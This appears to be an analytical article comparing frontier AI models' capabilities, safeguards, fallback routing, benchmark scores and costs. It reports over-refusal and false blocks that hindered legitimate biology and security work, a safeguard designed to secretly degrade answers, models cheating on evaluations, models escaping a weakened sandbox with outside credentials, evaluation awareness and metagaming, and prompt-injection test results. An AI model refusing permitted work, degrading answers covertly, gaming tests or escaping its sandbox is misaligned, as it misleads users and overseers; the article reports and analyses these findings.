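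Anthropic designed this safeguard so that users would not notice it. In the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would keep answering flagged requests, but less effectively. Anthropic named three ways to do this. It could change the prompt before the model read it. It could add a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, often extra ones attached to the model. With this last method, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not have had exactly the same weights when answering a flagged request. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

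Much of the criticism was about the secrecy. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research its developer dislikes. Dean W. Ball, a research fellow, called the practice "shockingly hostile", according to *Anthropic reverses course on hidden AI restrictions following developer backlash*. A researcher who gets a poor answer from such a model can't tell whether the idea was bad or the answer was deliberately degraded, and may abandon a good line of work.

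Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that a lab worried about AI accelerating its own development should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stop advancing, at least until another developer caught up. But Howard's plan would help other developers catch up, which is part of what Anthropic fears. The disagreement is about whether a fast-moving frontier is more dangerous than a larger number of developers close to it. thezvi thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for not wanting others to build frontier models with Fable.

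Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised for keeping the safeguard secret. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said it had first made the safeguard invisible because users can probe a visible one to find its limits. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false blocks. If that is right, a safeguard that users can probe may need to catch a wider range of requests.

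The company kept the restriction itself. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguard also protects the American and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, for example by stopping adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard, which interfered with the model while it worked, led to repeated reasoning failures and what it describes as apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase the measured signs of distress, and neither does the visible fallback that replaced it.

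### The score of a routed system

A customer who buys Fable 5 gets a mixture of two models, and the mixture depends on the customer's work. If the safeguards flag a share f of that work, the expected score is

score = (1 − f) × strong + f × fallback

where "strong" is the score of the main model and "fallback" the score of the model that takes over. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tests models on coding tasks taken from open-source projects. On its Diamond subset, with both models at the same reasoning effort, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The table applies the formula to those scores. In the last column, the fallback score is zero, as it would be for a developer who leaves the API on its default setting and does nothing about refusals.

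| Share of work flagged | Expected score with fallback to Opus 4.8 | Expected score if flagged work gets no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 5% | 28.5% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 26.1% | 23.4% |
| 80% | 16.6% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 13.4% | 0% |

A user with 5% of work flagged would hardly notice the difference in average quality, while one with 80% flagged gets something close to Opus 4.8 for most purposes. thezvi defended Anthropic's design with a similar comparison. He argued that the company was never going to offer the public an unrestricted Mythos, so the realistic alternative to Fable was using Opus all the time (the 100% row). The argument works best for people whose work rarely triggers the classifiers. Someone near the bottom of the table has little reason to choose the more expensive model.

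The formula is only approximate. Anthropic measured Fable 5's 29.3% with safeguards and fallback switched on, so that score already reflects any tasks that fell back. The formula also assumes that flagged tasks are no different from the rest, which can be checked against Terminal-Bench 2.1 results. On that benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back. The formula predicts 86.9% for Fable 5, but the model scored 84.3%.

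Some of that difference may be chance, since scores from a few hundred trials can be off by a point or two. But if Fable 5 matched Mythos 5's average on the tasks it completed alone, the trials that fell back to Opus 4.8 must have averaged only about 70%. The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to take over work that another model had begun. The formula would be more accurate if it used the main model's score on unflagged tasks and the fallback model's score on flagged ones, because overall averages can understate how much the safeguards lower performance.

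On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. But paddo points out that none of the 66 tasks is about cybersecurity. They come from fields such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics chip performance. The 5.1-point gap therefore looks like the result of false blocks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be noticeably smaller or larger. Anthropic also ran the test with older, less precise safeguards than the ones it released.

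### Why "less than 5% of sessions" is hard to interpret

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. thezvi described this as roughly 5% of queries, but a session can contain many queries, so the two rates can differ widely. If each query had a 0.1% chance of triggering the safeguards, independently of the others, they would trigger in about 5% of sessions with 50 queries and 39% of sessions with 500. An agent working on its own can easily reach 500 queries in a session.

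The share of requests flagged can therefore be much smaller than 5%, while the share of long sessions affected is much larger. The f in the formula measures work, so neither share matches it exactly. If a request is flagged early in a long task and the weaker model finishes the task, that one flag can affect most of the work. An average across all users is also of little use to a biologist, because at launch almost every session with questions about biology would have involved a fallback.

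### The weaker model can also be less safe

Fallback sends the most suspicious requests to an older model, which may be easier to misuse in other ways. Anthropic reports in the 5.1 system card, as quoted by paddo, that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned in tests than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

The same problem appeared in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one set of attacks, 64% of requests went to a fallback model. Some of those attacks succeeded, but none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. These results don't allow a fair comparison of the two models, because Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that its classifiers let through, and those may have contained milder attacks. paddo accepts that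 frequent fallback is to be expected in tests full of hostile cyber tasks. On a separate prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, 23% of Fable 5.1's runs fell back, and it still had the best result of any Anthropic model.

### OpenAI's filters and trained refusals

A model can still refuse a request after its filter is removed, because developers also train models to refuse some requests, and that training is in the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) separates the two effects by reporting how often its models completed advanced cyber requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, which removes the system-level filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further to refuse less, completed 95.0%, compared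 with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Turning off the filters therefore changed the result by half a percentage point, and nearly all of the rest came with the additional training. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past the prompts protecting stored passwords on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol with and without its filters, but GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain a method.

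These rates measure willingness more than skill. Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, so it can clearly write exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at finding previously unknown flaws and on ExploitGym, an easier test of turning known flaws into attacks. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on every task, which contradicts OpenAI's own results.

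Blue access can still be useful despite the 2.0% result. OpenAI built the test around requests that Sol tends to refuse, and it intends Blue mainly for work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, which the filters had also hindered. Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue fixes a gap that had prevented staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from using frontier models while handling a security incident.

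Mythos, like Sol with Blue access, gives vetted users the public model's weights with fewer filters. Some trained refusals remain in Mythos too, as the comparison with its fallback models showed. A company can change filters for each customer without changing the model, but to vary trained refusals it needs another set of weights, which it also has to test. OpenAI, for example, evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber separately against its risk thresholds before launch.

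### Fewer false blocks, up to Fable 5.2

False blocks reduce goodwill toward Anthropic and may lose it business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had said in June that it was starting cautiously and would narrow the safeguards over time.

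Anthropic began with biology. In August, it rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in detail with advice from experts, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly reach Fable, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to an Opus model. The 85% improvement that Anthropic mentioned when it launched Fable 5.1 in September refers to this change.

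Fable 5.1 brought a similar improvement in cybersecurity, with about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop occurred because Anthropic began to let Fable look for software flaws, which it had previously blocked. Fable 5.1 still does not handle requests to write exploits, to test a system by attacking it, or to look for flaws in compiled programs.

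Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about 55% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in November, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those were the only kinds of block, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three-quarters of the total under 5.1. Together, the two reductions in cybersecurity give about 84% fewer blocks than in the summer (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). For biology, the August and November reductions give about 91% fewer than at launch (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09). Both totals are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and at different times. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

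Some users are affected more than these averages suggest. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so a professional biologist without access to Mythos mostly gets answers from Opus 5. Opus 5 doesn't also take over blocked cyber requests, because it is strong enough at cyber tasks to have its own cyber classifiers, which fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology, so it can answer biology requests without such a fallback.

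Anthropic has partly moved from filters to training to restrict its models' AI research abilities. While training the 5.2 models, it limited their progress in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as making code run faster on AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. Anthropic says the models perform roughly as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas and reports no effect on related skills such as coding. thezvi notes that METR had tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. This is consistent with the limit having worked, though the two versions may differ in other ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a model, so the limit also applies to vetted Mythos users, and Anthropic could not lift it for one of them by switching off a classifier.

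## How large is the capability gap, and on which tasks?

In Anthropic's June tests, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits for a web browser ten times as often as Opus 4.8, but it reproduced known software flaws only 7% more often.

Both figures compare models with different weights. Anthropic said that Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's weights, performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions with no fallback.

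### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The tenfold gap comes from the Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 had a success rate of 88.4% and Opus 4.8 had 8.8%. The model had to pick a promising crash and turn it into an attack that read a secret and copied it to another directory, which JavaScript cannot normally do. Anthropic left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so an attack that succeeded in the test would not be enough to take over a real user's computer.

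Only a complete exploit earned full marks. A model got half marks for controlling the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the values the processor is working on. Opus 4.8 often got that far but rarely completed an exploit, so including the half marks in an average would make the gap look smaller.

Anthropic's other cyber tests gave smaller ratios:

| Test | What counts as success | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio |
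|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw from a description, in one attempt | 83.8% | 78.1% | 1.1 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Crashing patched open-source software through a memory error | 80.0% | 61.5% | 1.3 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Gaining some ability to write to the program's memory, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 1.8 |
| ExploitBench | Share of 16 stages completed towards control of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 2.0 |
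| Firefox 147 | A complete working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 10.0 |

Mythos 5 ran without safeguards in all of these tests. Anthropic reports the number of attempts and, for ExploitBench, a 300-turn limit, but not the reasoning effort setting. The ratio between Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's scores is higher for using a flaw than for finding one. At the highest level of OSS-Fuzz, where the attacker controls what the program does next, Mythos 5 succeeded on 13 targets and Opus 4.8 on none.

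Later models followed the same pattern. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. It succeeded 52.4% of the time on the Firefox test, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber test Anthropic reported. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5, a tier below Opus, was significantly weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks and scored lower on every automated test of AI research.

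### One gap in several units

In November Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on CVE Rediscovery, in which models search for 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people have already published. Opus 5.5 ran with its safeguards disabled. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, or about 1,639 flaws and 1,487. It gives no effort setting for either model. The same two percentages can describe a small gap or a large one:

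| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 89.6 − 81.3 | 8.3 points |
| Relative increase in flaws found | 89.6 ÷ 81.3 | 10.2% more |
| Ratio of flaws missed | 18.7 ÷ 10.4 | 1.8 times as many for Opus 5.5 |
| Ratio of the odds of success | (89.6 ÷ 10.4) ÷ (81.3 ÷ 18.7) | 2.0 |

A company checking its own code should care most about the flaws a model misses, about 190 for Mythos 5.2 and 342 for Opus 5.5, because someone else could still find them. An attacker may need only one flaw. If a program contains two, and each model finds each of them independently at the rates above, Mythos 5.2 would find at least one 98.9% of the time. Opus 5.5 would find at least one 96.5% of the time, so there is hardly any gap for that attacker until the flaw has to be exploited.

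thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mythos 5.2's lead shrinks if the models may submit only a limited number of reports, so part of the lead may come from submitting more candidates. Either model could also have read about some of the flaws during training.

Tests on new bugs avoid that second problem. Anthropic passed on results from an unnamed security firm, which found that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. That suggests Mythos has a real advantage on difficult bugs, though the comparison leaves out any bugs that Mythos missed and another model found.

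GDPval-AA compares models' answers on office work and rates the models with an Elo score, the system used in chess. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives Fable 5 a score of 1,932 and Opus 4.8 a score of 1,890. With the usual Elo formula, this 42-point lead means that Fable 5's work should win about 56% of direct comparisons. The article also describes the lead as a rise of 2.2%, but that percentage isn't very informative because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary.

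Anthropic's biology tests measure the models' help in working days, which are easier to interpret than a score. Teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult research scenario with a model's help. Graders then estimated how long it would take to reproduce the teams' reports without it. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, the estimate is 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These estimates depend on the graders' judgement, and saving more time on a plan doesn't make the plan workable. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

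### Coding, science and office work

At launch, Fable 5 had a small average lead over Opus 4.8. It scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and The Decoder puts the difference at 5.7%. Its lead varied much more across individual tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, over seven points ahead. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software projects, it scored 80.3% to Opus 4.8's 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, it scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8.

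Opus 5 then closed much of this gap. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it scored 70% on CursorBench 3.2, a coding test run inside the Cursor editor, while Fable 5 at maximum effort scored 70.5% at about twice the cost per task. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's assessment that Opus 5 was comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many tests and ahead on some.

By November the pattern was still uneven. These are some of the results that thezvi lists for the newest pair:

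| Test | Type of task | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 74.6% | 58.7% |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Coding in an editor | 60% | 58% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work in a command line | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| DRACO | In-depth research | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a program from its compiled form | 85.6% | 91.2% |

The science lead is large, but chance could explain the small gaps on the next three tests. The previous Fable and Mythos scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 each had a standard error of about two points. If the new scores are equally uncertain, the difference between them has a standard error of nearly three points, more than twice the measured gap.

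Opus 5.5 also scored higher on GDPval-AA and on AA-Briefcase, another test in which a judge evaluates finished work. thezvi uses Opus 5.5 by default and finds it better than Fable 5.2 for editing. On everyday work, then, a customer may see no difference or may prefer the cheaper model. But thezvi cites Fable 5.2's large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid freelance projects, as evidence that it can do work that no model could do before.

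### Sol, Terra and Luna

Comparing the three GPT-5.6 models shows how much capability a customer gives up by choosing a smaller one. On cyber tests, the loss is easiest to express as a number of model generations.

OpenAI gave the models 63 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system or decode a file to recover hidden text. It had picked challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved. Sol solved 96.7%. Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, the previous flagship. Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, the flagship before that. Terra was therefore less than one generation behind Sol, and Luna between one and two.

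Sol's siblings, Luna and Terra, did slightly less well on ExploitGym. Each of its 869 challenges starts from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel or ordinary software, and a model gets credit only if its exploit runs unauthorised code. OpenAI plotted success against the number of tokens each model wrote, with time limits of two and six hours. On that measure, Luna was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Terra with GPT-5.5, while Sol was ahead of them all.

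The siblings did better on health questions, where even Luna beat the previous flagship. HealthBench Professional, which covers the ways clinicians use a model, separates the models most clearly. All the health scores below are adjusted for answer length.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 51.8 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
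| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.6 |

On HealthBench Professional, Sol scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-5.5. Terra scored 5.9 points higher than GPT-5.5, or 68% of Sol's gain, and Luna scored 3.9 points higher, or 45%. Luna is ahead of GPT-5.5 on clinical questions but behind it at breaking into computers, so a single number of generations can't describe the capability gap on both tasks.

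Biology results were mixed. Of the three models, Sol scored highest on 350 virology questions about troubleshooting experiments (55.5%) and on finding errors in published (43.5%) and unpublished (48.0%) laboratory protocols. Thirty-six human virologists had averaged 22.1% on the virology questions. But Terra led with 84.1% on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down. That test has only 60 questions, so a score near 84% has a standard error of almost five points, and the order of the models could easily be due to chance.

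Terra also beat Sol, a larger model in the same family, at resisting malicious instructions hidden in search results and in data from other software. It withstood 94.6% of these attacks, compared with 91.0% for Sol and 89.7% for Luna.

### Why longer tasks can widen the gap

Anthropic claimed at launch that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. One possible reason is that longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. If one failed step fails the whole task, and the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A model that succeeds at 70% of steps completes it only about 3% of the time.

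| Steps | Stronger model (90% per step) | Weaker model (70% per step) | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 42 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 32 | 12 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.1% | 12 | about 150 |

The ratio between the two models' success rates grows with every step. The gap in percentage points is largest at five steps and then shrinks, because both rates approach zero. On a benchmark with very long tasks, two models could therefore score only a few points apart even though one is many times as likely to succeed.

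The OSS-Fuzz results fit this description quite well. Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 fell from 18.5 points for crashing a program to 14.2 for writing to its memory and less than two for controlling it completely. The ratio of their scores rose from 1.3 for crashes to 1.8 for memory writes, and only Mythos 5 achieved complete control.

METR uses a measure that suits this kind of comparison. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

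P = 2^(−t/h)

In the example above, the stronger model succeeds half the time on tasks of 6.6 steps, and the weaker one on tasks of 1.9 steps. The stronger model's horizon is 3.4 times as long, and this ratio does not depend on which tasks the tester chooses.

Some test results support the argument. The UK AI Security Institute gave Sol and GPT-5.5 expert-level cyber challenges, on which they scored 95% and 85%. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The gap was therefore 10 percentage points on the shorter tasks and 50 on the long one. If the 32 steps were independent, per-step success rates of 98.9% and 95.1% would produce these completion rates. With only ten attempts each, however, the true completion rates could be far from 70% and 20%. The two models are also successive flagships, not a flagship and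 its cheaper version.

In one of Anthropic's own tests, the models played the card game Slay the Spire and could keep notes in files. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. This suggests that memory is another reason for a lead on long tasks, since a model that uses its notes well can avoid repeating mistakes.

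Results on other long tasks do not fit this pattern. The UK AI Security Institute judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 on its simulated networks, despite the wide gap between them at writing exploits. Mythos Preview completed an industrial control range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Its successor, Mythos 5, never completed it, although it had scored at least slightly higher than Mythos Preview on all the shorter cyber tests in Anthropic's card. Opus 5.5's win on ProgramBench is another exception, because rebuilding a whole program is not a short task.

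The arithmetic leaves out recovery from mistakes. If each model notices and repairs half its errors, the success rates per step rise from 90% to 95% and from 70% to 85%, and the models complete 60% and 20% of ten-step tasks. The ratio between their completion rates falls from 12 to 3. If only the stronger model can repair its errors, the ratio rises to 21. Whether a longer task widens a gap therefore depends heavily on how well each model checks its work.

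Longer tasks may also require different skills. Writing an exploit takes more steps than finding a flaw, but it also takes additional knowledge, and Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, so the exploit gap can't be attributed to length alone. Length and skill are also hard to separate outside cybersecurity. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* describes Opus 5 as very good at contained tasks but able to lose its way when it has to run a whole project. He speculates that Anthropic focused its training on bounded tasks that another model assigns. If so, Opus 5 would fall behind on long projects even if it were just as reliable at each step.

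Overall, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's. Gaps often widen on long tasks that allow few mistakes, especially when measured as ratios, but task length alone does not predict which model will perform better.

### Scores that include refusals and fallback

A test of a public model measures its safeguards as well as its ability. On the practical biology test that Terra led, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 83.8% when it counted them as right. The first figure understates the model's ability, and the second probably overstates it. Counting every refusal as a failure makes a comparison between two sibling models misleading if one refuses more often.

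Fallback also distorts Fable 5's scores. The Decoder reports that about 8% of its tasks in the Artificial Analysis tests fell back to Opus 4.8, which scored about 61 on the index. If those tasks were typical, the formula for routed systems gives a rough estimate of 65.2 for Fable 5 alone, compared with its measured 64.9. The effect on the average is therefore small, but it could be much larger on a single test because fallback is concentrated in a few subjects.

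ProgramBench may be such a case, because Fable 5's classifiers blocked its whole category of task at launch. If Fable 5.2 still hands many of those tasks to Opus 4.8, Opus 5.5's 5.6-point lead is partly a lead over an older Opus model, and the underlying Mythos 5.2 might score higher. Leaving out every task that triggered fallback would measure the stronger model more accurately, but the score would no longer measure the product, and the excluded tasks might have been harder than the rest.

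### Effort, software and answer length

Changing the reasoning effort can affect scores more than changing the model. Digital Applied (2026), an agency citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 scored about 11.5% on FrontierCode Diamond at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort. That 19-point range is wider than the 16-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 at equal effort. Fable 5's low-effort score was also below Opus 4.8's 13.4%.

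Other models don't always benefit from more reasoning. GPT-5.5 stayed at 5% to 6% on the same test however much it reasoned. thezvi found that Opus 5 could repeat itself without making progress at high effort, and he suspects that medium is usually enough for the tasks it suits. A comparison at maximum effort may therefore pit one model at its best against another that is well past the point where more reasoning helps. Most of Anthropic's launch comparisons for coding used maximum effort. Its developer account, quoted by thezvi, recommended high as the default for Fable 5 and said that low or medium often beat previous models at their second-highest setting.

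A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, passes on the results and decides when to stop. Buntz (2026) notes in *How Claude Fable 5 stacks up against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5* that Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6% to 82.7% when Anthropic changed the harness. That 8.1-point rise is larger than Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the test. Comparing Mythos 5's new score with Opus 4.8's old one would give a gap of 13.4 points, most of it due to the harness. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness and 97.7% with one from the provider.

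Answer length can reverse the order of sibling models. Longer answers tend to earn more points on HealthBench because they have more chances to include something the graders want. OpenAI therefore deducts points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers. Terra led Sol by 58.7 to 55.6 on the main HealthBench test before this adjustment, and both scored 57.0 after it. The adjustment is reasonable because Sol's answers were about 500 characters shorter on average, but the tie depends on how many points OpenAI chose to deduct.

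### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test can't separate two models if both answer nearly everything correctly. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching this point for frontier models, which helps explain why Sol, Terra, Luna and GPT-5.5 score so close together on it and further apart on the Professional version. Sol scored 96.7% on the capture-the-flag test, so a better model could beat it by at most 3.3 points, and Sol's own lead might have been larger on harder challenges.

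A small gap between high scores can still matter. In CyberGym, Mythos 5 caused some kind of crash in 99.4% of tasks and Opus 4.8 in 95.7%. The difference is only 3.7 percentage points, but Opus 4.8 failed about seven times as often. That ratio is sensitive to errors in the test, because a few faulty tasks can account for much of a failure rate this low.

A test can also hide a capability gap when it is too hard for both models. The security company Irregular tested Sol and GPT-5.5 on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 11% of the easy challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 6%, but neither solved any in the hardest category. One model may still have come much closer than the other to solving them.

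### Cheating

METR detected an unusually high rate of cheating when it measured Sol's time horizon, and did not consider the result a robust measure of the model's ability. A model cheats if it passes a test in a way the rules forbid, for example by exploiting a bug in the program that grades its work.

For example, suppose a model passes 60% of eight-hour tasks, but a third of those passes involve cheating. The model's horizon is longer than eight hours if the tester accepts those passes, but shorter if the tester counts them as failures, which lowers the success rate to 40%. Neither figure is quite right, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR relied on other evidence, including incidents OpenAI had shared with it, to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

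OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that made Sol more persistent. But Sol's rate was not high in every set of tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, it attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

Cheating rates also differ greatly between Anthropic's models. The company tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5's rate was almost the same as Mythos 5.2's, at 3.3%, so such cheating probably distorts comparisons between those two very little. But a test that failed to detect it could overstate Mythos 5's ability relative to Mythos 5.2.

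### Models that suspect a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did this more often than any other recent Claude model. Evaluation awareness can raise or lower a model's score.

Fable 5.2's score on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, may understate how well it would run an actual business. Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark, reported that the model recognised the test and treated failing suppliers and customer complaints as possible traps. It placed small orders without bulk discounts, which limited its losses but also its profits. Andon Labs considers this only a partial explanation for the poor result, because Fable 5.2 also negotiated badly, paid 40% more for goods and had trouble with memory. Some of the commentators whom thezvi quotes replied that the model's suspicion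 was correct, since it was in a test.

The GPT-5.6 evidence is harder to interpret because two sets of tests point in opposite directions. OpenAI used another model to search Sol's reasoning for metagaming, meaning thoughts about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Sol showed more metagaming than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, especially one with impossible coding tasks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran its own tests. In 16% of samples, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The tests differ, and a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

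A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily hide its abilities. When Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, its accuracy did not fall. In another Apollo test, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of the samples where it seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A model that adapts its behaviour to the wrong purpose could do better or worse than usual, so there is no simple way to correct its score.

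OpenAI found almost no metagaming when it had Sol continue past conversations from ordinary use. Such conversations are more realistic than a benchmark, but few have a single correct answer, so they are better suited to studying a model's behaviour than to measuring the capability gap between two related models.

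## What does the gap do to the price of capability?

Claude Opus 5 nearly matched Claude Fable 5 at about half the cost on CursorBench 3.2, a benchmark Cursor builds from real sessions in its code editor. Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* reports that, at maximum effort, Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32 per task and Opus 5 scored 70.0% at $8.23.

If the score is the share of tasks solved, each solved task cost $24.57 with Fable 5 (17.32 ÷ 0.705) and $11.76 with Opus 5. Over 1,000 tasks, a customer who chose Fable 5 would pay $9,090 more and get five more tasks solved, at about $1,800 each. Cursor warns that small differences in score may not mean anything. If Fable 5's true lead were two points, each extra solved task would cost about $455. If it had no lead, the customer would pay the extra $9,090 without getting any more tasks solved.

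### The efficient frontier

A cost-capability curve plots a model's score against its cost per task at each reasoning effort setting a customer can choose. On CursorBench 3.2, Fable 5 ranged from 62.1% at $4.46 (low effort) to 70.5% at $17.32 (maximum). Opus 5 ranged from 62.8% at $2.55 to 70.0% at $8.23. For each of Fable 5's four lower settings, some setting of Opus 5 scored higher and cost less.

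The efficient frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, consists of the versions that no other version beats on both cost and score. A customer who cares only about those two things has no reason to buy anything else. The table shows the upper part of the frontier on CursorBench 3.2, and its last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Version and effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task | Cost of each extra solved task |
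|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum | 61.1% | $0.39 | $0.64 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 64.9% | $2.31 | $3.56 | $51 |
| Opus 5, high | 66.7% | $3.91 | $5.86 | $89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 67.2% | $5.69 | $8.47 | $356 |
| Opus 5, extra high | 69.3% | $7.35 | $10.61 | $79 |
| Opus 5, maximum | 70.0% | $8.23 | $11.76 | $126 |
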